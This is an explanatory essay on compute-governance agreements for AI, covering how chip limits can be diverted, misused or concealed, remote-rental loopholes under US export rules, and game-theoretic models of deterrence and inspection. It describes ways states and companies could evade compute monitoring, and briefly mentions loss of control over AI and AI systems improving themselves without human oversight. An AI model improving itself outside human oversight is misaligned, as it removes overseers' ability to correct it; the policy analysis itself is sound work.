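# Incentives to Divert or Misuse Compute Under Compute-Governance Agreements

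## What compute agreements restrict and how they can be broken

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware that trains and runs it. "Compute" means processing capacity, and for advanced AI nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. Writers usually measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. A compute-governance agreement limits who may hold such chips or what the holders may do with them.

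As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the compute used to train AI. Detailed proposals for one exist, some countries control chip exports, and the United States and China have recently begun a limited dialogue. Whether an agreement would hold depends a good deal on incentives. A state, company or chip broker might gain by secretly breaking the limit, and monitoring and penalties are supposed to make that not worth the risk. Weak penalties plausibly encourage cheating, but testing this against cases first requires a clear account of what counts as cheating.

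### Why the rules attach to chips

Developers train an AI model by running a program that processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both consist of arithmetic operations, each of which counts as one FLOP. Training runs are measured by their total FLOP, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

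The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, so MIRI's *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements treats training compute as a useful though imperfect proxy for capability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI under present conditions as a threat to human survival.) Compute is also easier to control than algorithms or data, because chips sit in buildings, draw power, and can be counted by an inspector, while anyone can easily copy algorithms or data and send them anywhere.

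Few firms can make frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with several near-monopolies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips require. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. With so few producers, chips can feasibly be counted at the source, unlike products such as laptops. Chips already in circulation are harder to count. The paper cites Epoch AI's estimates of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres never train AI.

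Most chips that run AI models can also train them. An agreement therefore cannot confiscate the "training chips" without also affecting the commercial industry, and when an operator says that a facility only does inference, the other parties need a way to check. Some companies now sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects these to be inefficient at large-scale training, if they work for it at all, but does not rule out that a determined state would use them anyway.

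### Licences, domestic thresholds and proposed treaties

Export licences are the oldest of the existing arrangements. Under US rules, a seller needs government permission to ship advanced AI chips to China, and the permission can depend on who will use the chips and for what. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which he calls the company's second-tier product. China never consented to this limit, so a Chinese buyer who evades it does not break a Chinese commitment. Export controls are therefore an imperfect guide to how parties to a treaty would behave.

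Domestic law takes a different approach, imposing duties once compute passes a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has additional duties to the regulator. The regulator has jurisdiction over the developer and can rely on the courts to back it.

A treaty would apply a threshold between states, which have no such court above them. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four do not specify a threshold. The other four, all from 2025, set thresholds that are far apart, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's table. These are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to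 prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Prohibits training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Rules on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
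| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^20 |

The proposed limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while 100,000 of them need more than nine months to reach 10^27. The strictest proposal therefore forbids training that a mid-sized company could do in one modest building, while the loosest forbids training that only a very large data centre could finish in a reasonable time. A lower threshold puts more actors in a position to cheat, and Koopmanschap and Barten observe that enforcement grows more expensive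 as that number rises. They nevertheless expect pressure to lower the threshold, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, and a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering it.

The table includes a separate limit on post-training, which is further training of an existing model, because without one a party could keep improving a model finished before the agreement. It also includes hardware rules because examining the equipment can reveal its speed but not the total FLOP used in a training run. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins under Scher and colleagues' proposal, and about five years to reach its prohibition threshold.

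### Diversion, misuse and concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the control regime, preventing forbidden work inside monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. Each problem corresponds to a kind of violation.

Diversion is moving chips from a permitted owner, place or purpose to one the agreement forbids. For example, a distributor might obtain a licence to deliver servers to a data centre in Malaysia, then ship them on to a buyer in China after they arrive.

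Misuse means running forbidden work on chips that stay where their owner declared them. For example, the operator of an inspected data centre might report that its chips are serving a chatbot while using half of them for a few weeks to train a model above the threshold.

Concealment means keeping chips out of the agreement's monitoring when they should have been declared. For example, a state joining the agreement might declare nine of its ten large clusters and omit the tenth, which is in an unmarked industrial building.

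A single scheme can break an agreement in more than one of these ways. The servers that left Malaysia, for example, will presumably end up at an undeclared site and be used to train a model. The distinction is still useful because a different safeguard fails in each case. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties could track every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden capacity among chips that existed when the agreement began.

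Other conduct resembles a violation without being one. Under a 10^25 FLOP limit, a developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 has complied. If other parties object, their remedy is to redraft the rule. The scope for such lawful avoidance depends on what the rule counts. MIRI warns that close monitoring of large data centres gives would-be cheaters a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. This may be legal if the agreement limits only what happens at a single site, but it only hides a violation if the agreement limits the run's total compute.

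Open withdrawal is also different because the other parties know about it. Many treaties allow a member to leave after giving notice, and some, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require the departing state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a four-month notice period for a compute treaty, because a signatory might need to leave if a non-signatory began building a rival facility, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. That period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements whose notice periods Finke cites. A state could misuse the exit clause by secretly preparing a forbidden training run and giving notice on the day it is ready, and the preparation may well have been a violation already. The parties also don't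 always agree that an exit was valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Operators and developers can also break an agreement by mistake. An operator might miscount the chips in a warehouse, or a developer might underestimate the total compute for a run that had to restart several times. An undeclared rack looks the same to inspectors whether someone forgot it or hid it, so they can only infer intent from evidence such as the size of the discrepancy and how readily the operator corrects it.

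### A hard case: renting compute abroad

Suppose a Chinese company wants chips more advanced than the H200 but cannot lawfully import them, so it rents remote access to a cluster of them in a third country. The chips have not moved or changed owners. Is this a violation, and if so, of which kind?

Until November 2026, using advanced AI chips remotely was probably a lawful way to avoid US export controls, although the matter was not entirely settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A new rule, in force since 19 November, changes this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing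 the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' prohibition threshold in under six weeks and Aguirre's in about a century.

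Above that threshold, renting out the computing power without a licence now counts as misuse under the definitions given here. The Chinese company gets the computing power, as it would through diversion, but the chips are still where the supplier delivered them, possibly years ago. According to the National Law Review, chips already installed can come under the licence requirement when the use of their capacity changes. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

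The violator is less obvious. The rule places duties on those who supply the hardware and those who possess it after export, so the operator is responsible for what the tenant does. If the tenant lies about its parent company, the operator may have made an honest error, but the rule leaves little room for that excuse. Jones Day explains that "knowledge" under the rule includes awareness of a high probability, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers that they will be presumed to have known of the forbidden use if a data centre withholds information about its customers.

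A company could seemingly still stay below the rule's trigger by renting 500 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting a contract between two connected sites would not work, because the rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres. Even below the trigger, BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk. The rule's legal basis is also in some doubt. WilmerHale reports that BIS had earlier pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority without one.

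A treaty would classify the same rental differently. If the host country were a party and the training run stayed below the threshold, the tenant's nationality would not matter. Renting could then give a country outside the treaty the use of chips it was not allowed to buy. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, only the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for non-parties. Two others require providers to check their customers' identity.

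### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

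An analysis in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to increase transparency between rivals, without verification or enforcement. That seems right, since even the incident channel still lacked an agreed trigger after the summit. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

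Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when negotiations would begin. Bessent described a more definite understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns who authorises an attack and does not limit how much compute either side has. The only new limit on Chinese compute that month was the US rule on renting compute, which Washington imposed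 alone and which took effect the same week as the meeting.

The United States and China had scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. By early December they had not agreed on a limit on compute or any arrangement for declaring or inspecting chips. The newest American commitments are domestic. On 3 December the White House met six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to set dates under an AI safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists external audits, internal controls and board reviews of compliance as milestones, but no ceiling on training compute.

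## What a violator could gain from hidden compute

No treaty caps training compute yet, so the temptation to violate one has to be inferred from what states and companies want, from formal models, and from the looser promises about compute that companies have already made.

### Ambition, fear and a better model sooner

A state might secretly train a forbidden model to gain a lasting lead. If the model were good enough at cyberattack, weapons design or AI research, rivals might never catch up. This is breakout, a violation that gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. A state may also cheat without wanting a lead, because it suspects that its rival is already cheating and doesn't want to be the only one complying. Good evidence of the rival's compliance would reassure a state with this fear, but a state that wants a lead might see the same evidence as an opportunity to cheat.

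A company wants a better model sooner than its competitors, because customers and investors tend to follow the leader, and a few months' lead can be worth a great deal even if nobody expects it to last. A company also answers to a government that can fine it or prosecute its managers, although a government that quietly welcomes the forbidden model may not investigate closely. A chip broker, by contrast, wants only the markup on the sale.

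*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled a race of this sort. Developers need a number of steps to reach a large final prize, and they earn a smaller benefit at each step. Those who skip safety precautions save the cost and move faster by a factor *s*, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their earnings. An inspector may also catch them at any step, and they then earn nothing for that step. The researchers then let a population of simulated developers imitate whichever strategy earned the most.

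When the prize was large and near, skipping precautions was the winning strategy unless the probability of disaster exceeded 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of careless development relative to careful development. The developers as a group would have been better off taking precautions at any probability above 1 − 1/*s*. If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, carelessness therefore wins despite being bad for the group whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Neither threshold depends on the chance of getting caught. In one simulation, the inspector caught careless developers half the time and the risk of disaster was 60%, yet carelessness still dominated because getting caught forfeited only one step's earnings, which were trivial next to the final prize. When the prize was far off, a high enough chance of detection kept most developers careful.

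The precautions in this model are safety procedures, but a company deciding whether to train above a threshold faces much the same choice. The result supports the idea that weak penalties encourage cheating, if "weak" means small compared with the prize. A fine that deters a company ten years from its goal may not deter one that expects to reach it within a year.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years, with no penalty for breaking the promise.

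Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for the spare capacity that the company hands out between quarterly budgets. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

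OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. That summer, five US senators asked the company in a letter whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold the commitment over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

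The team's complaint and the company's answer could both be accurate. The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI also pledged this compute to a research problem and expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count towards the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the figure meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The reports are good evidence that the team did not get enough compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge.

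Anthropic has since reported that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026). This percentage is not comparable to OpenAI's, because OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date.

The OpenAI case is at best suggestive evidence about compute agreements. OpenAI promised to use compute for a particular purpose, not to refrain from using it, and no rival was party to the promise and able to retaliate if OpenAI broke it. The executives who allocated chips had products to launch and risked little beyond bad publicity if the safety team got fewer. But the promise's vague wording explains the outcome about as well as the lack of a penalty does, since a penalty would have been hard to apply until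 someone had settled how to count the 20%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether an agreement can survive without penalties depends on which of two games the parties are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. An agreement between such players fails unless something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs.

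In the stag hunt game, hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by staying if they expect the others to stay, and by going after a hare if they expect the others to leave. An agreement between such players can hold without penalties, but only while each is confident enough that the others will keep it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out when an AI agreement between two powers would be a stag hunt. (The guarantees in the title are a proposed processor on each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done, or block forbidden work.) They give a value of 1 to the situation in which both sides comply. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race outright, relative to that. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both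 sides, and P(W|D) is the probability that the side which defects first goes on to win if no catastrophe occurs. Losing the race and suffering the catastrophe both count as 0. Once a violation comes to light, the other side abandons the agreement too and both race. Neither side gains by cheating on a compliant partner as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is then 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the violator's chance of winning exceeds 1/1.35, or about 74%. They think good verification would make a chance that high very unlikely, because the other side would discover the cheating early and start racing before the violator was far ahead.

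The same values can produce either game, depending on how quickly the other side discovers the cheating. The table compares a violator who wins 60% of the time with one who wins 90% of the time. Its third row adds to Aarne and Petrie's model the assumption that two sides who both cheat from the start have even odds of winning.

| | First violator has a 60% chance of winning | First violator has a 90% chance of winning |
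|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 1 each | 1 each |
| One violates first | Violator 0.81, other side 0.54 | Violator 1.22, other side 0.14 |
| Both violate from the start | 0.68 each | 0.68 each |
| Resulting game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the stag hunt, a state that is sure its rival is complying should comply too. A state that is unsure would lose 0.19 by cheating on an honest rival and 0.135 by staying honest with a cheat, so it should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 42% likely to be complying. If the first violator's chance of winning is 70%, still below the 74% at which cheating on an honest rival becomes worthwhile, the state needs to be 83% sure. A state may therefore break an agreement because it suspects its rival of cheating, even when it would not benefit from cheating on an honest one, so monitoring has to do more than keep the violator's odds just under 74%.

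### How far to trust the 74%

If catastrophe is likely enough, even a state that is certain to win does better by cooperating than by cheating. With P(W|D) set to 1, the condition for cooperation becomes P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5. The paper misprints this threshold as 1/U(W). The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2, and the error matters most for very ambitious states. At a U(W) of 4, the printed formula implies that cooperation is stable at any P(doom) above 25%, but the correct threshold is 75%.

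U(W), the value of winning, is also the parameter with the least support. Aarne and Petrie estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. At 2, the violator needs only a 56% chance of winning, and at 10 it needs 11%. Their finding that agreements could be stable "given reasonable parameters" depends largely on the assumption that great powers have little desire to become more powerful.

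Aarne and Petrie based their 10% for P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raised the figure because an uncoordinated race is presumably more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind. The result depends less on P(doom) than on U(W). The violator needs a 70% chance of winning if P(doom) is 5%, and a 67% chance if it is zero. However, deterrence depends on how high the potential violator thinks the risk is, and a head of government may think it is much lower than a machine-learning researcher does.

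Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since most states would rather lose to a human rival than to a hostile AI. Dropping that assumption makes cheating more attractive. If losing the race is worth half as much as the agreement, the chance of winning a violator needs to justify cheating falls from 74% to 61%.

They also apply the condition to the decision to join an agreement, and suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might sign. With the values in their main example, that state would not sign, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is above 1. It would sign only if it believed that P(doom) was above about 17%, or if it extracted concessions that made the agreement at least 8% more valuable to it.

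The violator's odds also depend on the agreement's design. If the agreement only verifies what chips are doing, every party still has unrestricted chips and can respond to a violation immediately. That keeps P(W|D) near one half, but it also means a very fast and dangerous race if the agreement collapses. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, violations should be rarer, but a state that got around the block would have a larger advantage because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. The model includes no sanctions, so the only consequence a violator faces from discovery is that the other side will start racing too.

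### What hidden chips could train

A violator's chance of winning depends partly on what it can train before anyone notices. Suppose each hidden H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is 40% of its top speed, as in the earlier examples. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 289 days on 10,000 hidden H100s, or about 29 days on 100,000.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s has somewhat more computing power than the one used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an H100 is equivalent to about three A100s. By that estimate, GPT-4's cluster was equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

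A model may not need 10^26 FLOP of training compute to advance the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than that, and many with much less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass that threshold in a month.

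Better algorithms also make a given cluster more useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

| Hidden H100s | Training time with today's algorithms | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
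| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 482 days | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |

Two sixfold gains multiply to 36, so if the estimate holds, 1,000 hidden chips in late 2028 could do as much in 80 days as 36,000 chips can with today's algorithms. A cluster too small to matter when the parties sign could therefore become worth hiding a few years later, and small clusters are presumably easier to hide.

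A violator does not need to train a new model from scratch. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Much of a model's ability can thus come from further training of an existing base. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty caps such post-training at 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden H100s would reach in about seven hours.

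Anthropic's disclosure prompted an argument on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, called it bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, and another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's wording covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If so, matching it with methods three times as efficient would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's reading of the wording is fair, and it means that the most dangerous capabilities may still need a cluster of 10,000 chips or more.

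### Why the gain might be small

If secret training leads to a race that ends in a loss of control over AI, the state that cheated suffers along with everyone else. This shared risk should restrain an ambitious state that takes the danger seriously. It does less to restrain a frightened state, because that state believes its rival is already racing and that the danger exists whether or not it joins in.

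Chips are also not enough to make a good model. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against o3's 149. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If a leading developer can use that much compute and get a disappointing result, a secret project with fewer experienced staff and poorer data could easily do worse. It would also need chips for experiments as well as for the final run, so the training times in the table are closer to a minimum than to a realistic schedule. Because algorithms matter, a small cluster is more dangerous in the hands of people who know the best methods and less useful to anyone else.

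A company also has the problem of selling a model it was not supposed to train. It could keep the model for internal use, or release it and lie about the compute. The lie might be hard to disprove from the model's quality alone, since McCandlish says in IT之家's report that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

The lead from a secret training run may be short. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^25 FLOP and a violator secretly uses 10^26. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the compliant parties can match that model within the cap about 15 months later. Under a cap of 10^24, they would need about two and a half years, so a stricter limit makes the same secret run more valuable. Both figures assume that the violator makes no further progress in the meantime and that the agreement does not slow algorithmic research.

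A state that used a secret model to develop better algorithms could lengthen its lead during the 15 months, provided that nobody discovered the project first. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, according to Infobae, and Kaplan warns against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

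## How detection and penalties combine to deter cheating

A government that expects to gain from a secret training run still has to consider what happens if the other parties find out. Suppose complying is worth zero to the government and an unpunished violation is worth G. If the other parties punish the violation, the government loses G and suffers a further loss L, which might be a fine, an embargo or the collapse of an agreement it valued.

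### The deterrence condition

Two things must happen before the violator pays anything. Someone has to detect the violation, which happens with probability p, and the other parties then have to punish it, which happens with probability q. On average the violator therefore gets

(1 − p × q) × G − p × q × L

Compliance is the better choice when this is negative, which means

p × q > G / (G + L)

Suppose that, compared with complying, a party gains 10 if it cheats and goes unpunished, and loses 5 if it is punished. The chance of punishment must then exceed two thirds to deter cheating. If the parties punish only half of the violations they detect, that chance cannot exceed one half, so even perfect detection will not deter cheating. Raising the loss to 30 lowers the threshold to one quarter. Detecting more than half of violations is then enough, even if only half of the detected violations are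 punished.

Inspectors can raise p with more visits and better instruments. They have little influence over q, which depends on governments that may have trade or alliances to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the probability of detection needed for an agreement on superintelligence is always below one, so verification need not be perfect. That is right if punishment reliably follows detection, but in the example where L is 5 and q is one half, even perfect verification would not be enough.

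Gary Becker put this argument in economic terms in 1968, writing about ordinary crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974 reprint) assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted. A treaty violator could do the same, because inspectors can seize chips but the owner may already have copied the trained model. That would make the violator harder to deter, because p × q would have to exceed G/L. With a G of 10, an L of 5 would then never deter, and an L of 30 would require a p × q above one third instead of one quarter.

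Becker also pointed out that raising a fine costs almost nothing, while detecting more offenders requires spending on police and courts. If offenders cared only about the average punishment, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. One difficulty is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh, so q falls as L rises. Another is that the studies of seven felonies Becker cites usually found that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which Becker takes as a sign that they like risk. Governments may view risk differently from criminals, but a government that would break a treaty for the chance of a decisive lead is presumably not very cautious.

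The value of p also depends on which route the violator takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator goes where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 15% of those in hidden clusters. Unless hiding a cluster is much more expensive, the relevant p is 15%. Even if punishment is certain, that is below the 25% needed for deterrence when L is 30.

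Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms-control treaties, with q set to 1. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to a pause in AI development between two countries. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other fails to respond, and 1.0 if the other discovers the advance in time and restarts its own programme. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, so the chance of detection has to exceed only 32% to deter cheating.

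This example includes no sanctions. L is the value of the agreement that the violator destroys, so an agreement with weak formal penalties can still deter cheating if its members want to keep it. However, the payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values behind them. A 32% chance of detection also means that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that regarded a rival's breakout as fatal would be unlikely to accept those odds. In Gan's model, pushing the chance of success below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost well over what either country gains from the agreement.

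### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed, but in practice inspectors choose how often to inspect and adjust to what they expect the inspected state to do. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the first game-theoretic models of this problem, called inspection games, to Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, when the purpose was to monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Most of the early work concerned a nuclear test ban, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996). In Dresher's game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The other side can count the inspections, and it violates in at most one period.

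*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of these studies. In the simplest game, the inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other side chooses whether to violate the agreement. An inspection costs the inspector c, and an undetected violation causes it a larger loss, D. We assume for now that an inspection always uncovers a violation in time to prevent the harm, and that punishment always follows.

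| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspector −c | State 0, inspector 0 |
| State violates | State −L, inspector −c | State G, inspector −D |

If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state violates, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each side randomising at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Inspecting costs c, while not inspecting carries an expected loss of D times the violation rate, so the inspector is indifferent when that rate is c/D. The state is indifferent when the inspection rate is G/(G + L), the same threshold as before.

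Suppose c = 1, D = 20 and G = 10. When the penalty L is 5, the inspector inspects 67% of the time and the state violates 5% of the time. Raising L to 30 reduces inspections to 25% of the time, but the state still violates 5% of the time.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, concluded that higher penalties do not reduce crime in equilibrium, and applied the same reasoning to regulation and economic sanctions. The usual belief that higher penalties reduce crime assumes that the probability of police enforcement stays the same whatever people do. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone. The result does not require very sophisticated players. The same equilibrium holds if the public and the police merely switch to whichever behaviour has been working better for them.

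This result holds only when the penalty is large enough that a state certain of inspection would expect to lose by cheating, so it is consistent with the claim that weak penalties encourage cheating. Tsebelis notes that if a sanction hurts a country less than misbehaving benefits it, the country will always misbehave. In the earlier example, where q is one half, a state certain of inspection still expects to gain 2.5 by cheating when L is 5, so it always cheats. When L is 30, it expects to lose 10, and violations drop to 5%. Raising L further to 90 leaves them at 5%.

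Above that point, the rate of violations depends on the inspector's own costs and benefits. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the rate of violations. Raising the penalty can also reduce violations if the inspector profits from it. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In that model, the rate of fare-dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. A treaty inspectorate normally receives nothing when a government pays a penalty, so it is more like the police in Tsebelis's model than the ticket inspectors in Munich.

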